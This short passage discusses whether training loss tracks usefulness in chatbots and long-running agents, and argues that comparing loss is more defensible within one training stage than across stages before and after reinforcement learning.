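
There is good evidence that a more useful chatbot can have a higher loss than its base model. The evidence for today's long-running agents is limited, because none of these studies measured both loss on ordinary text and success on long tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Without those measurements, comparing loss across training stages is unreliable. It is more defensible to compare models at the same stage, as Cursor did in its smaller experiment.
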